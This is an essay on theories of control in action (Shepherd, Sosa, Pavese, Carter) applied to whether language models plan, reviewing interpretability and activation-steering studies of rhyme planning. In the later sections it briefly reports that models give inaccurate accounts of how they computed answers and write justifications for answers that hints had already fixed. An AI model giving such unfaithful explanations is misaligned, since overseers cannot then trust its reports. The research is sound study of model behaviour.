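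Shepherd grants that this has some appeal, since we pick out deviance by intuition and perhaps can pick out non-deviance the same way. But he thinks our intuitions about Robin mislead us, because we imagine a wind that could easily have blown differently. If the wind and the tree are dependable, he treats the shot like Kawhi's strange baskets and counts Robin as hitting the target intentionally. Otherwise, he considers the hit lucky. Calling manifestation primitive gives us no way to settle the disagreement, whereas we could at least find out how dependable the wind is.

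The comparison with the glass is also imperfect. The ray would have shattered almost anything, so the glass's fragility made no difference, whereas Robin's aim did, as Sosa accepts. A closer parallel would be a wind that carried every arrow to the target, however badly the archer shot it. We should indeed doubt then that the archer's skill explained the hit.

### Wu's appeal to attention

Wu looks for the answer in psychology. An agent can usually act on many things, and on each in many ways, which Wu calls the Many-Many Problem. The philosopher at the table could reach for the glass, his pen or his notes, and he could push, lift or ignore any of them. His intention to knock over the glass biases his attention towards the glass and links seeing it to pushing it. Wu thinks an intention gives an agent control when it solves the problem in this way. A creature with only one possible response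 to one possible target would not face this problem, and Wu says its behaviour would be only a reflex.

Wu's account helps explain how people exercise control, which a table of success rates does not. It also suggests what goes wrong when the philosopher trembles, since his intention didn't select the tremor from a range of possible responses. But an intention can also direct attention by accident. Suppose the philosopher's intention makes him so nervous that his eyes dart about at random, settle on the glass and trigger a push. Wu requires attention to be "appropriate", but this doesn't help because, as Shepherd argues, we would first need to know which links are deviant. And if every link that leads to the intended behaviour is appropriate, the requirement rules nothing out and the accident counts as control.

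Shepherd also doubts that a link between intention and attention found in people sets the standard for every kind of agent and action. Wu could still be right about most human action. Attention may be how people usually achieve their high success rates, even if it isn't what makes those successes controlled.

Beliefs, like intentions, can cause a result in a deviant way. In Gwen Bradford's account of achievement, someone competently causes a result when she has enough justified true beliefs about how her activity is causing it. Shepherd replies with a variant of Davidson's climber case, in which the climber's hand trembles because he believes that letting go of the rope will kill the other man. The belief is true and well supported, but it loosens his grip by unnerving him. Anyone who explains control by knowledge therefore has to say how the agent must *use* what she knows.

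### The case for knowledge

In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese defend a version of Anscombe's view that anyone acting intentionally knows what she is doing. They base this on a theory of control, which Carter and Shepherd (2023) set out and then criticise in *Intentional action and knowledge‑centered theories of control*. As Carter and Shepherd describe the theory, someone is in control of what she is doing at a given time if and only if she knows at that time that she is doing it and knows this in virtue of exercising her knowledge of how to do it.

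The theory explains several awkward cases in the same way, by the agent's lack of knowledge. Artemis hits a real deer through a papier-mâché one, but she doesn't know she is shooting a deer, because her belief is true only by luck. Alvin can't know that he will lose a fair lottery, however likely that is, so on this theory he doesn't control the loss, which matches Pavese's intuition. Susie is wrong about why Joe finds her smoking annoying, so she doesn't know how she annoys him. Shepherd's account can already deal with Artemis's case, but it still has difficulty with Alvin's and Susie's.

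Pavese also argues that knowledge is part of explaining why a success wasn't a fluke. If Alice walks to the Colosseum, we would normally explain her arrival by mentioning her true beliefs about where it is. But if those beliefs could easily have been false, her arrival would still look like luck. Shepherd agrees that a good explanation must show that the success wasn't a fluke, but he thinks a reliable plan can sometimes do this without any belief.

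Another of Pavese's arguments concerns new situations. Psychologists use the Novel Tool Test to see whether people can do a familiar task with an unfamiliar tool, such as turning a screw with a coin or eating yogurt with a fork. According to the leading theories, people who pass draw on what they know about how familiar tools work. Someone who understands that a screwdriver works because its blade fits the slot can see that a coin might do the same. Pavese thinks this capacity for novel behaviour separates skilled agents from highly reliable automata. Shepherd could include novel circumstances when he measures success rates, and his account might then *predict* that a skilled agent will cope with them. But Pavese says it can't *explain* how the agent copes, because it leaves out what the rates depend on.

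This seems right about explanation, since a success rate with coins doesn't explain why someone thought of using a coin. But Shepherd allows that knowledge explains many human skills, and denies only that every skill requires it. An agent who could turn screws only with a screwdriver would have little depth, in Shepherd's sense, but she might still have excellent control over turning them, and it would be odd to say she had none. It is also unclear whether the person with the coin needs *knowledge*. If she had read about coins and screws in an unreliable book that happened to be right, her belief might not amount to knowledge, but the coin would turn the screw just as well.

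Stanley and Williamson make adapting to circumstances central to skill, which they describe as a disposition to form the knowledge one needs to guide an action. A skilled boxer, for example, keeps learning where his opponent's guard is open. The punch that follows manifests his skill only indirectly, because the skill lies in acquiring the knowledge. This explains why they don't count El Oso's strength as skill, and it fits the way skilled people constantly respond to new information. But it makes performance oddly inessential to skill. They suggest that someone's skill may grow as she becomes disposed to learn more facts, or to learn them faster, but Shepherd points out that more facts can distract her. Stanley and Williamson's account then seems to imply that she could become more skilled while performing worse.

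### Two sprinters and a high jumper

Shepherd describes two sprinters, Dan and Dave, who differ in ability but believe exactly the same things about how to sprint. They have had the same coach and training since childhood. Neither knows his own times, and each intends only to run fast, using the techniques he has learned. Dan reliably runs 100 metres in under 10 seconds, at about 9.92, while Dave can't do better than about 10.06. The only difference is physical, such as the elasticity of their calf muscles. Shepherd says that Dan can intentionally run 100 metres in under 10 seconds and Dave can't, so their beliefs don't explain the difference.

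Dan and Dave both have plenty of beliefs, so this doesn't show that sprinters can do without them. But it is a problem for Pavese, who holds that anyone who can do something intentionally knows how to do it, and that knowing how consists in knowing facts and doesn't include strength or fitness. On her view, if Dan can intentionally run under 10 seconds, he must know some fact that Dave doesn't. She could reply, not unreasonably, that Dan doesn't run under 10 seconds intentionally, since he only means to run fast and neither aims at a particular time nor knows that he has achieved it.

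Harriet is a high jumper with a visual defect that makes the bar look higher than it is. She therefore plans to jump harder than she otherwise would, and she clears the bar more reliably than she would with normal sight. Shepherd concludes that a plan can be good without being accurate. This seems right, but Harriet may still know that she is jumping over the bar and that jumping hard is how to do it. She is wrong only about the height. Susie's mistake is more serious, because it concerns which of her actions produces the result. So Harriet is a counterexample to the claim that everything in a plan must be true, but not obviously to Beddor and Pavese's theory.

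Shepherd gives other examples in which the agent seems to have no relevant belief. Mele once heard a knock at his office door and answered it out of habit, and he doubts that he had any belief about whether he would succeed. Pavese replies that intending to do something may itself involve believing that one will probably do it, in which case Mele did have the belief. An animal defending its burrow for the first time is harder to explain this way. It sees an intruder, lowers its brow and flares its nostrils, and the intruder leaves. Shepherd says that if the animal does this reliably, it is skilled at defending its burrow without having any beliefs about how to do it. Pavese might say that the animal is only a reliable automaton, but would then need to explain why an automaton can't have control.

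Pavese's appeal to teaching leads to a similar impasse. When a tennis coach tells a pupil that she is holding the racket wrongly, the pupil seems to improve by changing her beliefs. Shepherd answers that Björn Borg could improve without instruction, by hitting a ball against a garage door. Pavese says this misses the point, because lessons could have improved Borg's tennis too. They surely could have, but knowledge can improve a skill without being part of every skill.

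### Control without knowledge

Carter and Shepherd first object that Beddor and Pavese's account of control is circular. On that account, an agent in control exercises her knowledge of how to act. Exercising this knowledge presumably involves carrying out an intention, and not by way of a tremor. But the natural way to exclude the tremor is to say that the agent carries out her intention with control, which is what the account was meant to explain. Sosa's notion of manifestation might avoid the circularity, but Carter and Shepherd think it is more natural to regard manifesting competence as what control is, in which case the account is still circular.

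They also offer cases in which someone seems to have control without knowledge. In an example from Sosa, Simone is training to be a pilot. Trainees go to sleep and wake up strapped into a cockpit, which may be real or a perfect simulation. Today Simone is in a real plane, and she shoots her targets accurately. She arguably doesn't know that she is shooting real targets, because she could easily have been in the simulator, but her shots look well controlled. Carter and Shepherd change the story of Artemis in the same way. She now sees ten real deer and hits the one she aims at, but invisible forcefields surround the other nine. If she had aimed at any of those, her arrow would have bounced off.

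If Beddor and Pavese deny that Simone and this second Artemis are in control, it is hard to see why other narrowly avoided dangers wouldn't remove control too. Carter and Shepherd imagine someone dancing the macarena while, on the other side of the world, a maniac tosses a coin to decide whether to blow up the planet. The coin lands tails, so she finishes her dance. It would be strange to say that she wasn't in control of her steps just because the coin might have landed heads.

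The other option is to say that Simone and Artemis do know what they are doing. Many philosophers would object that knowledge must be safe, meaning roughly that the belief would still be true in most similar situations where the person formed it the same way. But some philosophers reject this requirement, and Carter and Shepherd acknowledge studies in which most people without philosophical training attributed knowledge in cases of this type. So this reply seems easier to defend than it first appears.

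Cases of frequent failure are more damaging because they don't depend on such unusual surroundings. The footballer Megan Rapinoe got 48 per cent of her shots on target, not counting penalties, and the golfer Justin Rose led his tour by sinking 43 per cent of putts from 10 to 15 feet. Both surely have a good deal of control. But while Rose's ball is rolling towards the hole, he doesn't normally know that he is sinking the putt, since he misses most putts from that distance. In their paper on Pujols, Shepherd and Carter had already concluded that intentional action is compatible with much more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is.

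A weaker theory might require Rapinoe to know only that she is using some suitable means, such as putting a certain spin on the ball. But if she got the spin right only 65 per cent of the time, she wouldn't know that she was doing that either. Defenders of the theory could look for something more basic that she does know she is doing, but Carter and Shepherd see no reason why every controlled action must contain a part that is free from risk. They add that someone who can raise her chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent by concentrating seems to have more control when she does so, even though she may not know in either case that she is succeeding.

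Pavese thinks that degrees of belief can amount to knowledge, so she could also reply that Rose may know he is *fairly likely* to sink the putt, and that this is enough for control. But Alvin knows that he is very likely to lose the lottery. If knowing the odds were enough for control, the theory would lose one of its main attractions, which was that it explained why Alvin lacks control.

Carter and Shepherd use two stories about a baseball player called Ichiro to test the idea that control requires only knowledge of *how* to do something. In one, he is the best in the league against left-handed pitchers who throw fastballs, and hopeless against everyone else. He has control when he faces the right pitcher, but he doesn't know how to hit baseballs in general. In the other, he faces an underarm pitcher for the first time. He has no idea whether his usual method will work, but he tries it and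 hits the first pitch. Carter and Shepherd say that Ichiro had control over making contact, because his talent made the old method fairly reliable, but he didn't know that it was a way to hit such a pitch until he had done it.

The underarm pitch is also a small counterexample to Pavese's view of novelty, because Ichiro copes with it without knowing that his method suits it. But he still knows a great deal about batting, which may partly explain why his old method transfers so well.

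Carter and Shepherd suspect that control often explains knowledge, and not the other way round. Suppose someone tells Jim about three routes up a climbing wall, and he believes he can manage them all, but two require moves he could rarely perform. He knows how to climb the wall only by the third route, apparently because it is the only one on which he has enough control. The example is persuasive for climbing, but in other cases, such as opening a safe with a combination, an agent may have control only because she knows something.

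### Different kinds of control

These philosophers may partly be describing different things. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, compares control to colour. Anything coloured must be red, blue or some other particular colour, but defining colour as redness would be a mistake. Kelley thinks control likewise comes in many specific forms, and that Pavese's theory describes at most one of them.

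On Kelley's account, an agent controls her movement when she aims at it, her success is no accident, and her aim and other facts about her explain why it is no accident. Each condition can take different forms. The aim might be an intention, a desire or practical knowledge, and success can be non-accidental in different ways. One basketball player can make an ordinary free throw when she is tired, in cold air or outdoors. Another can choose whether the ball goes in off the backboard, off the front of the rim or cleanly through the net, but only in very precise conditions. Kelley says that both have significant control. Shepherd's success-rates, with the plan held fixed, measure the first player's kind of control, and Bishop's sensitivity test measures the second's.

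Kelley's account helps with disputes about whether control "really" requires flexibility or knowledge, but it is very permissive. Kelley accepts that even Davidson's climber has some control over dropping his partner, because the same intention would have unnerved him in many similar situations, but adds that this control is slight and not the kind that intentional action requires. This leaves open which kind intentional action does require, and Shepherd, Sosa, and Beddor and Pavese would still give different answers.

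### What evidence would each view ask for?

Suppose Mina says she can pick locks. To test her control as Shepherd understands it, we would give her many locks, in good and bad light, when she is fresh and when she is tired, and count how many she opens. We would also record how she opens them, in case some open only because she shakes them in frustration. Mele and Moser would compare her results with those of someone who pokes about at random. Sosa would check that she was awake and had working tools before counting a failure against her, but he could not determine by further measurement whether a particular success manifested her competence. On Wu's view, we would also check that her intention directed her attention to the parts of the lock that matter.

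For Pavese, a useful test would be to replace Mina's picks with a hairpin. Shepherd can count the result as one more success rate, so we would learn more from how she adapts than from whether she succeeds. If she understands what a pick does, she should reject a strip of rubber without trying it, but if she has only a large stock of habits, she may have to try everything. Stanley and Williamson would look for similar evidence within a single attempt, by checking whether she learns things about the lock that guide her next move.

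Beddor and Pavese's theory also requires Mina to know what she is doing while she does it. We could stop her halfway and ask which pins she has already set, but her answers might be a poor guide to her control. Carter and Shepherd mention a patient, D.F., whose brain condition left her barely able to recognise shapes. When researchers asked her to judge the angle of a slot, she made gross errors, such as taking horizontal for vertical. But when they asked her to post a card through it, she began turning the card to the correct angle as soon as she raised her hand. Philosophers disagree about whether D.F. had the information in some other form, so even her case doesn't clearly show control without knowledge.

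The theories disagree most clearly about difficult locks. If Mina opens four in ten locks of a kind that most locksmiths can hardly ever open, Shepherd can say that she has considerable control over opening them. Beddor and Pavese would have to say that she lacks control on most attempts, including successful ones, because she doesn't know that she is opening the lock until it opens.

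## Do language models have plans, and do those plans produce what they write?

Mina obviously intends to open the lock, so we can start by counting how often she succeeds. We can also count a language model's successes, but the count is evidence of control only if the model has a plan and the plan helps produce the text. Researchers have started to check this by looking for planned words in a model's activations and then altering those activations. Most use rhyming couplets, because a writer who waits until the last moment to choose a rhyme may find that no word fits.

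### Applying Shepherd's conditions

Suppose a model has just read the first line of a couplet, and a pattern in its activations stands for the word "rabbit". Shepherd sets three conditions on a plan-state. The easiest to test is whether the pattern helps bring about the result, because we can change the pattern and see whether the second line changes. It is harder to show that the pattern represents a goal, or that it belongs to an agent and not just to a sub-system.

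Training teaches a model to predict text, so the pattern might only be a forecast that the line will end with "rabbit". A forecast can also cause what it predicts. A nervous waiter may drop a tray because he expects to, without planning to. We could tell a forecast from a plan by interfering. If someone steadies the tray, the nervous waiter is relieved, whereas a waiter who meant to drop it would try again. Similarly, we could change the model's text halfway through the line and see whether it adjusts the later words so that the line still ends with "rabbit".

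Shepherd expects a detailed account of a particular agent's psychology to show which states belong to the agent. For a language model, a rough guide might be how widely a state affects the output. A state that affects word choice throughout a line more plausibly belongs to the whole system than one that affects only the spelling of the next word.

### Whose plan would it be?

The plan could belong to the trained network, to one conversation, or to the character the model plays. The network is the fixed set of numbers that training produced, and it may be running thousands of conversations at once. If it were the agent, it would have thousands of separate plans at once, such as ending a line with "rabbit" and preparing a tax return, and none of them could affect the others. People have unrelated plans too, but they can usually notice when two conflict and drop one.

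A single conversation seems a better candidate, because the activations that stand for "rabbit" exist only while the model is processing that conversation and can influence only what it writes there.

The character sometimes has different goals from the model that writes it. Suppose a user asks for a poem by a schoolboy who tries to rhyme and can't. The schoolboy plans to rhyme and fails, but the model has done what the user asked. If the model's activations represent a word that just misses the rhyme, that plan isn't the schoolboy's, just as a villain's plan to kill someone isn't the novelist's. When the character is the ordinary helpful assistant, the two sets of goals mostly coincide, so it hardly matters which we use. I would therefore attribute plans to the conversation and mention the character only when its goals differ. We still have to choose whose goals to use before we count successes,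 because the model succeeds when it writes the schoolboy's failed rhyme.

### Is a language model an agent at all?

Shepherd doesn't think control is enough for agency. Engineers call a system controlled when they can model it as having goal-states and processes that drive it towards those states, and he accepts that such a system may not be an agent. Discussing chess skill, he says the best players are now computers, which are "arguably not agents". He adds only that they are special-purpose machines.

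Shepherd's general view is that an agent is a system whose structure makes it appropriate to apply standards to its behaviour, at least some of which it can meet. He imagines a system that needs to fall into a gap but can only move in one direction along a surface. It occasionally falls in, but he says it doesn't even tend towards agency. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that backs away from obstacles and sets off in a new direction, comes closer. The philosopher Tyler Burge counts it as a primitive agent. Shepherd doesn't commit himself, but he finds key ingredients of agency there: standards apply to the creature's behaviour, the behaviour makes sense in light of them, and it meets them fairly reliably. He declines to turn these into a definition.

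Language models meet these criteria fairly well. We can say what counts as a good answer to a request, and a model's output varies sensibly with the request and is often good. Shepherd allows a biologist to derive standards from a creature's functions as well as its needs, and a model has functions. John Hyman requires even less for agency. He finds it wherever a thing causes a change, and he includes machines among complex agents. Shepherd objects that this account explains too little, since ice that cools a tongue would then be acting.

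But we might say these standards are ours and not the model's. A paramecium that swims into poison dies, but nothing happens to a model that misses a rhyme. Shepherd thinks a system begins to set standards for itself when it can represent goals. Sean Foran thinks agency begins at about the same level, where an animal's perception of an object shapes its movements. Whether a model reaches this level depends on what its activations represent.

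Another objection is that models fail in odd places, but patchy competence doesn't rule out agency. Philosophers often give the digger wasp as an example of similar failure. It leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it inspects inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, apparently over and over, though real wasps may be less rigid. Chimpanzees are inconsistent too. They seem to take account of what a rival has seen when they compete for food, but fail to do so in a cooperative task. Susan Hurley concludes that an animal can have "islands of practical rationality", and people also reason badly in predictable circumstances. A language model might be an agent that is rational in an unusual set of areas. It is at least not special-purpose in the way a chess computer is.

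In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) discuss a sceptical argument specifically about planning. Kambhampati and others argue that a system that spends the same time on every token can't reason in a principled way on its own. Maar and colleagues reply that people are limited planners too, and still plan ahead when they speak. Choosing a rhyme also requires much less than principled reasoning.

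If models aren't agents, Shepherd would have to deny that they have plan-states, but he could still say they have control in the engineer's sense. Either way, we need to know whether models represent goals and whether those representations affect what they write.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know when the model chose "rabbit".

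Raw activations are hard to read, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million "features", many of which are active only for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They could then trace which features had contributed to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected cues about sound and meaning to come together at the last word.

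The second network is only an imitation, so the researchers checked this by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model described the hunger as "a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The "rabbit" features normally promote features for comparisons, which helps explain why the original line contains "like a". In the carrot poem, interfering with the planned words had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break.

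The researchers also tried inserting a plan by activating the model's feature for "rabbit" or "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" feature led to a line about a meadow. One of the "rabbit" lines ended with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

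This is good evidence that something in the model works like a plan. At the line break, the "green" feature has the effects we would expect of a goal, because it influences both the ending and the words that prepare for it. Its content alone doesn't make it a goal, since the feature is also active when a text merely mentions the word.

These experiments don't show that the model always plans ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their features missed some. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The 70 per cent success rate is for plans that the researchers inserted, so it doesn't measure how often the model carries out its own plans.

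### Planning forwards and backwards

A model's output can be predictable even when the model has no plan. Suppose a model only ever prints the even numbers in order. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could probably predict what the model will print ten steps later, though the model has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two requirements for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, which they call forward planning, and must also cause it to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

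Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some idea of which noun will follow. They tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Where "an" was correct, only the largest model chose it more than 80 per cent of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features' activity to zero made models do worse on sentences that needed "an", and multiplying it by five corrected many of the failures.

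The results for couplets were more mixed. The largest model produced a proper rhyme for about 60 per cent of first lines. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to 40 per cent of the time, so they were planning forwards. But the intervention did not make the words leading up to the new rhyme suit it any better.

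The features suggest that these models write most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. As the line nears its end, other features become active and make the model retrieve the sound from the first line. The models showed a few signs of planning over shorter distances, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and used the difference to push the model from one rhyme to the other:

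s = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

Adding *s* to the activations at a single token is a form of steering, which means changing what a model writes by adding a pattern to its activations. In all but the models worst at rhyming, steering made the new rhyme appear about as often as the old one had. For example, after a first line about a house of "reddish brick", one model wrote that the house endured "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it.

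To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme word more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with, and did so about as often for lines written under steering. Steering a model towards a different answer to a question also changed the article before the answer, from "an" for "eye" to "a" for "heart". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

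The two papers study some of the same models, so their disagreement probably comes from their tests. Maar and colleagues ask whether the words leading up to a rhyme make it more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether those words help produce the rhyme while the model is still being steered, and the steering could easily hide a small contribution. A weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme might therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

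### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for information about the upcoming rhyme in the activations of 14 open models at the line break. In the largest models of each family, probes could often predict the rhyming word from these activations, even though the word was eight tokens away on average. To test whether the models used this information, they took a first line that ended with "fright", replaced some of its activations with those from a version that ended with "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". In one case where it did, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

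Each figure below comes from 100 lines and shows how often the rhyme switched when the activations at one position were replaced in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

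Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break. In the other 13 models, the figure for that position was never above 7 per cent. The large Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it, apparently because they could use the rhyme word itself. From the probes alone, we might have credited these models with a plan at the line break that did not affect what they wrote.

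Smaller models give similar results. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) replaced everything at the line break in a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters, using poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. The fourth line switched to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin doesn't take this to refute the findings about Claude, a much larger model. The result also needn't conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, who found that steering worked at the last word of the line in every model but had a pronounced effect at the line break in only two sizes of Gemma.

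Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to a Gemma 2 model of the same size, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no plan for "habit". One group of features responded to the sound and another to phrases about compulsion, such as "had to grab", and the two combined only at the last word. But the same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python programmers specify with the number 1. A feature for "1" was active well before the model wrote that number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

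These negative results count against a specific plan, such as ending the line with "habit", but they don't rule out a vaguer one. A shopper who can't remember what is on her list may still plan to buy whatever is on it, and check the list when she gets to the shelves. Similarly, a model that looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme might still plan to end the line with a word that rhymes. It would then make sense to measure the model's control over whether the line rhymes, but not over which rhyming word it uses.

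All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Several of the studies found more planning in larger models, so the newest models may well plan further ahead, but we can't infer how far from these experiments.

### Getting it right without the plan

A model can also represent a goal and reach it every time without the representation causing its success. Suppose a user asks for the line after "Twinkle, twinkle, little star". The model's activations may represent that the line should rhyme with "star", and the line it writes will almost certainly end with "are". But the model has seen the song so often that it would probably write the same words even if we erased the rhyme from its activations. Its success would be reliable and would match the goal, but it would fail Shepherd's test, which requires the plan to be among the causes.

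Someone can rely on memory and still control what she does. When she recites a poem on purpose, her intention to recite it triggers her memory of it. The model may likewise control whether it gives the next line of the song, but it doesn't control whether that line rhymes.

Habit, like memory, can produce the right word without a plan's help. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, features for the coming noun were about as common before "a" as before "an". But switching them off made almost no difference when the right answer was "a", the more common word, which the models tended to write anyway. So when a model writes "a biologist", it may already represent the noun, but that has little effect on its choice of "a". The plan's effect is visible only where habit would give the wrong answer, so we could learn very little about a model's control from a high score on a test full of easy cases.

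Sometimes both routes operate at once. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. After they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the longer route can override the shortcut, but not how much each contributed to the original answer. The same difficulty arises for plans, although Texas is a step in the reasoning here and not a goal.

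It also follows that a plan may have helped produce the output even if removing the plan leaves the output unchanged. The shortcut may produce the same output once the plan is gone, just as the prankster would have knocked over the glass if the philosopher hadn't.

We can't rely on a model's own account of how it did something. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer and working out the last digit separately. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. On Shepherd's view, this mistaken explanation doesn't reduce the model's control over the sum.

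A plan that the model writes out beforehand can mislead for a similar reason. Maar and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others, who used hints to push models towards a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote out reasoning to justify it. The written steps look like a plan for finding the answer, but the hint had probably already determined it, so the steps may have played no part in producing it.

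### What happens when researchers change the goal?

The simplest intervention is to remove a suspected plan, but the result can mislead, because almost any damage might stop a model from writing a particular word. Nainani and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when the altered model writes nonsense. They also draw none when the target word already appears in the prompt, since the model might only be copying it.

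Replacing one goal with another is more informative, because random damage might stop a line from rhyming with "fright" but would hardly ever make it rhyme with "fear". When Ma and Rui checked this by inserting zeros, or activations from a sentence about the weather, at the rhyme word, the new rhyme almost never appeared.

Even a successful replacement shows only what a state can do when researchers put it there. Likewise, Frankie's intention could produce a home run, but that told us little about his control. Many of these experiments also use unnaturally strong signals. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, multiplied the features for the new rhyme by seven. Ma and Rui inserted activations that the model itself had produced, which is closer to how it normally runs, but they acknowledge that the largest Gemma model might use the rhyme at the line break only after researchers intervene.

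Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens in a model. Ma and Rui found five heads in the largest Gemma model that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break. When they changed only what these heads passed on, the rhyme switched 57 per cent of the time, nearly as often as when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer (63 per cent). They used only five pairs of prompts, so both figures are rough. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Maar and colleagues found two heads that accounted for between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect of steering in four examples.

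Shepherd's test of deviance needs this kind of detail because we can't say how often a route succeeds until we can recognise when the model has taken it. With the heads identified, someone could record whether they carried the rhyme on each attempt, and compare the success rates when they did and when they didn't.

### Knocking the text off course

If a model has a goal and not just a forecast of what it will write, it should sometimes recover when its text goes wrong. One of Jacopin's experiments happens to test this. Jacopin injected the word "around" into the small Gemma 2 model at a line break and suppressed the original rhyme, hoping to change the rhyme at the end of the next line. Instead, the model wrote "around" as the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and in none without the intervention.

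The model often continued the line much as it would have without the injected word. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," still ends on the poem's own rhyme. When Jacopin injected the word without suppressing anything, 164 lines out of 720 ended on that rhyme, compared with 220 without interference. The injection reduced rhyming, though not consistently across the four poems, and the model often still reached the rhyme. But it still had access to the earlier lines, so we can't tell whether it had kept a goal or found the rhyme again when it needed one.

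In the experiment, lines that ended with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38. This is weak evidence that the inserted plan worked, because some of those lines ended with "around" itself. Without them, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

A tougher test is to disturb the model throughout its answer, as McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated topic. They set the strength so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions, and it began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge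 model gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of them restarted in 7,892 answers. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that returned to the question without one.

The model's own off-topic text is enough to make it start again, even when there is no interference to detect. Earlier work by Lindsey suggests that models can sometimes detect changes to their activations, so McKenzie and colleagues tested whether this explained the restarts by copying the beginning of a steered answer into a fresh run without steering. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering. When it restarted, it improved its answer about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about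 half under steering.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, because the steering continues. The researchers took 447 answers in which the model had recovered and compared three kinds of text on a separate scale of relevance. Steered text without an on-topic opening scored 8.7. When they gave the model an on-topic opening of the same length as the recovered passage and let it continue under steering, the result scored 30.4. The text that the model had written after correcting itself scored 54.5. On-topic words therefore account for only about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from something inside the model that resists the steering.

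McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features that seem to play some part. Switching these off reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, whereas switching off random features didn't reduce recoveries. But the 26 are a mixed group, and they don't claim to have found a mechanism that monitors the answer. When they trained a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer, which suggests that phrases like "wait, that's not right" are easier to learn than the ability to recover.

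Recovery by rereading can still be a form of control. A student who rereads her essay, sees that she has wandered off the question and returns to it is surely in control of what she writes, and Shepherd's account doesn't require her to detect the problem in any other way. But we don't know whether a representation of the task brings the model back to the question, since the question is still in its context and may be enough by itself.

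We could test whether the representation or the prompt controls what the model writes by changing the goal and disturbing the text in the same run, then seeing whether the model returns to the new goal or the old one. Hanna and Ameisen came close to this when they gave models a second line that suited the original rhyme, with the last word missing, while steering them towards a new rhyme. The models chose the new rhyme about as often as they did when they had written the line themselves under steering. So the altered representation could override a line that suited the original rhyme. But only one word was missing, so the models didn't have to work their way back to the new goal.

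## Which prompts, seeds and contexts should be varied, and what should be held fixed?

We might measure a dart player's control by varying her tiredness, the light and the noise in the pub. For a language model, we can vary the seed, the context and the prompt. For example, to measure how much control a model has over the length of its texts, we could ask it for exactly 50 words about tides. We can repeat this request thousands of times, but we have to decide what to change from one run to the next.

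### Seeds and contexts

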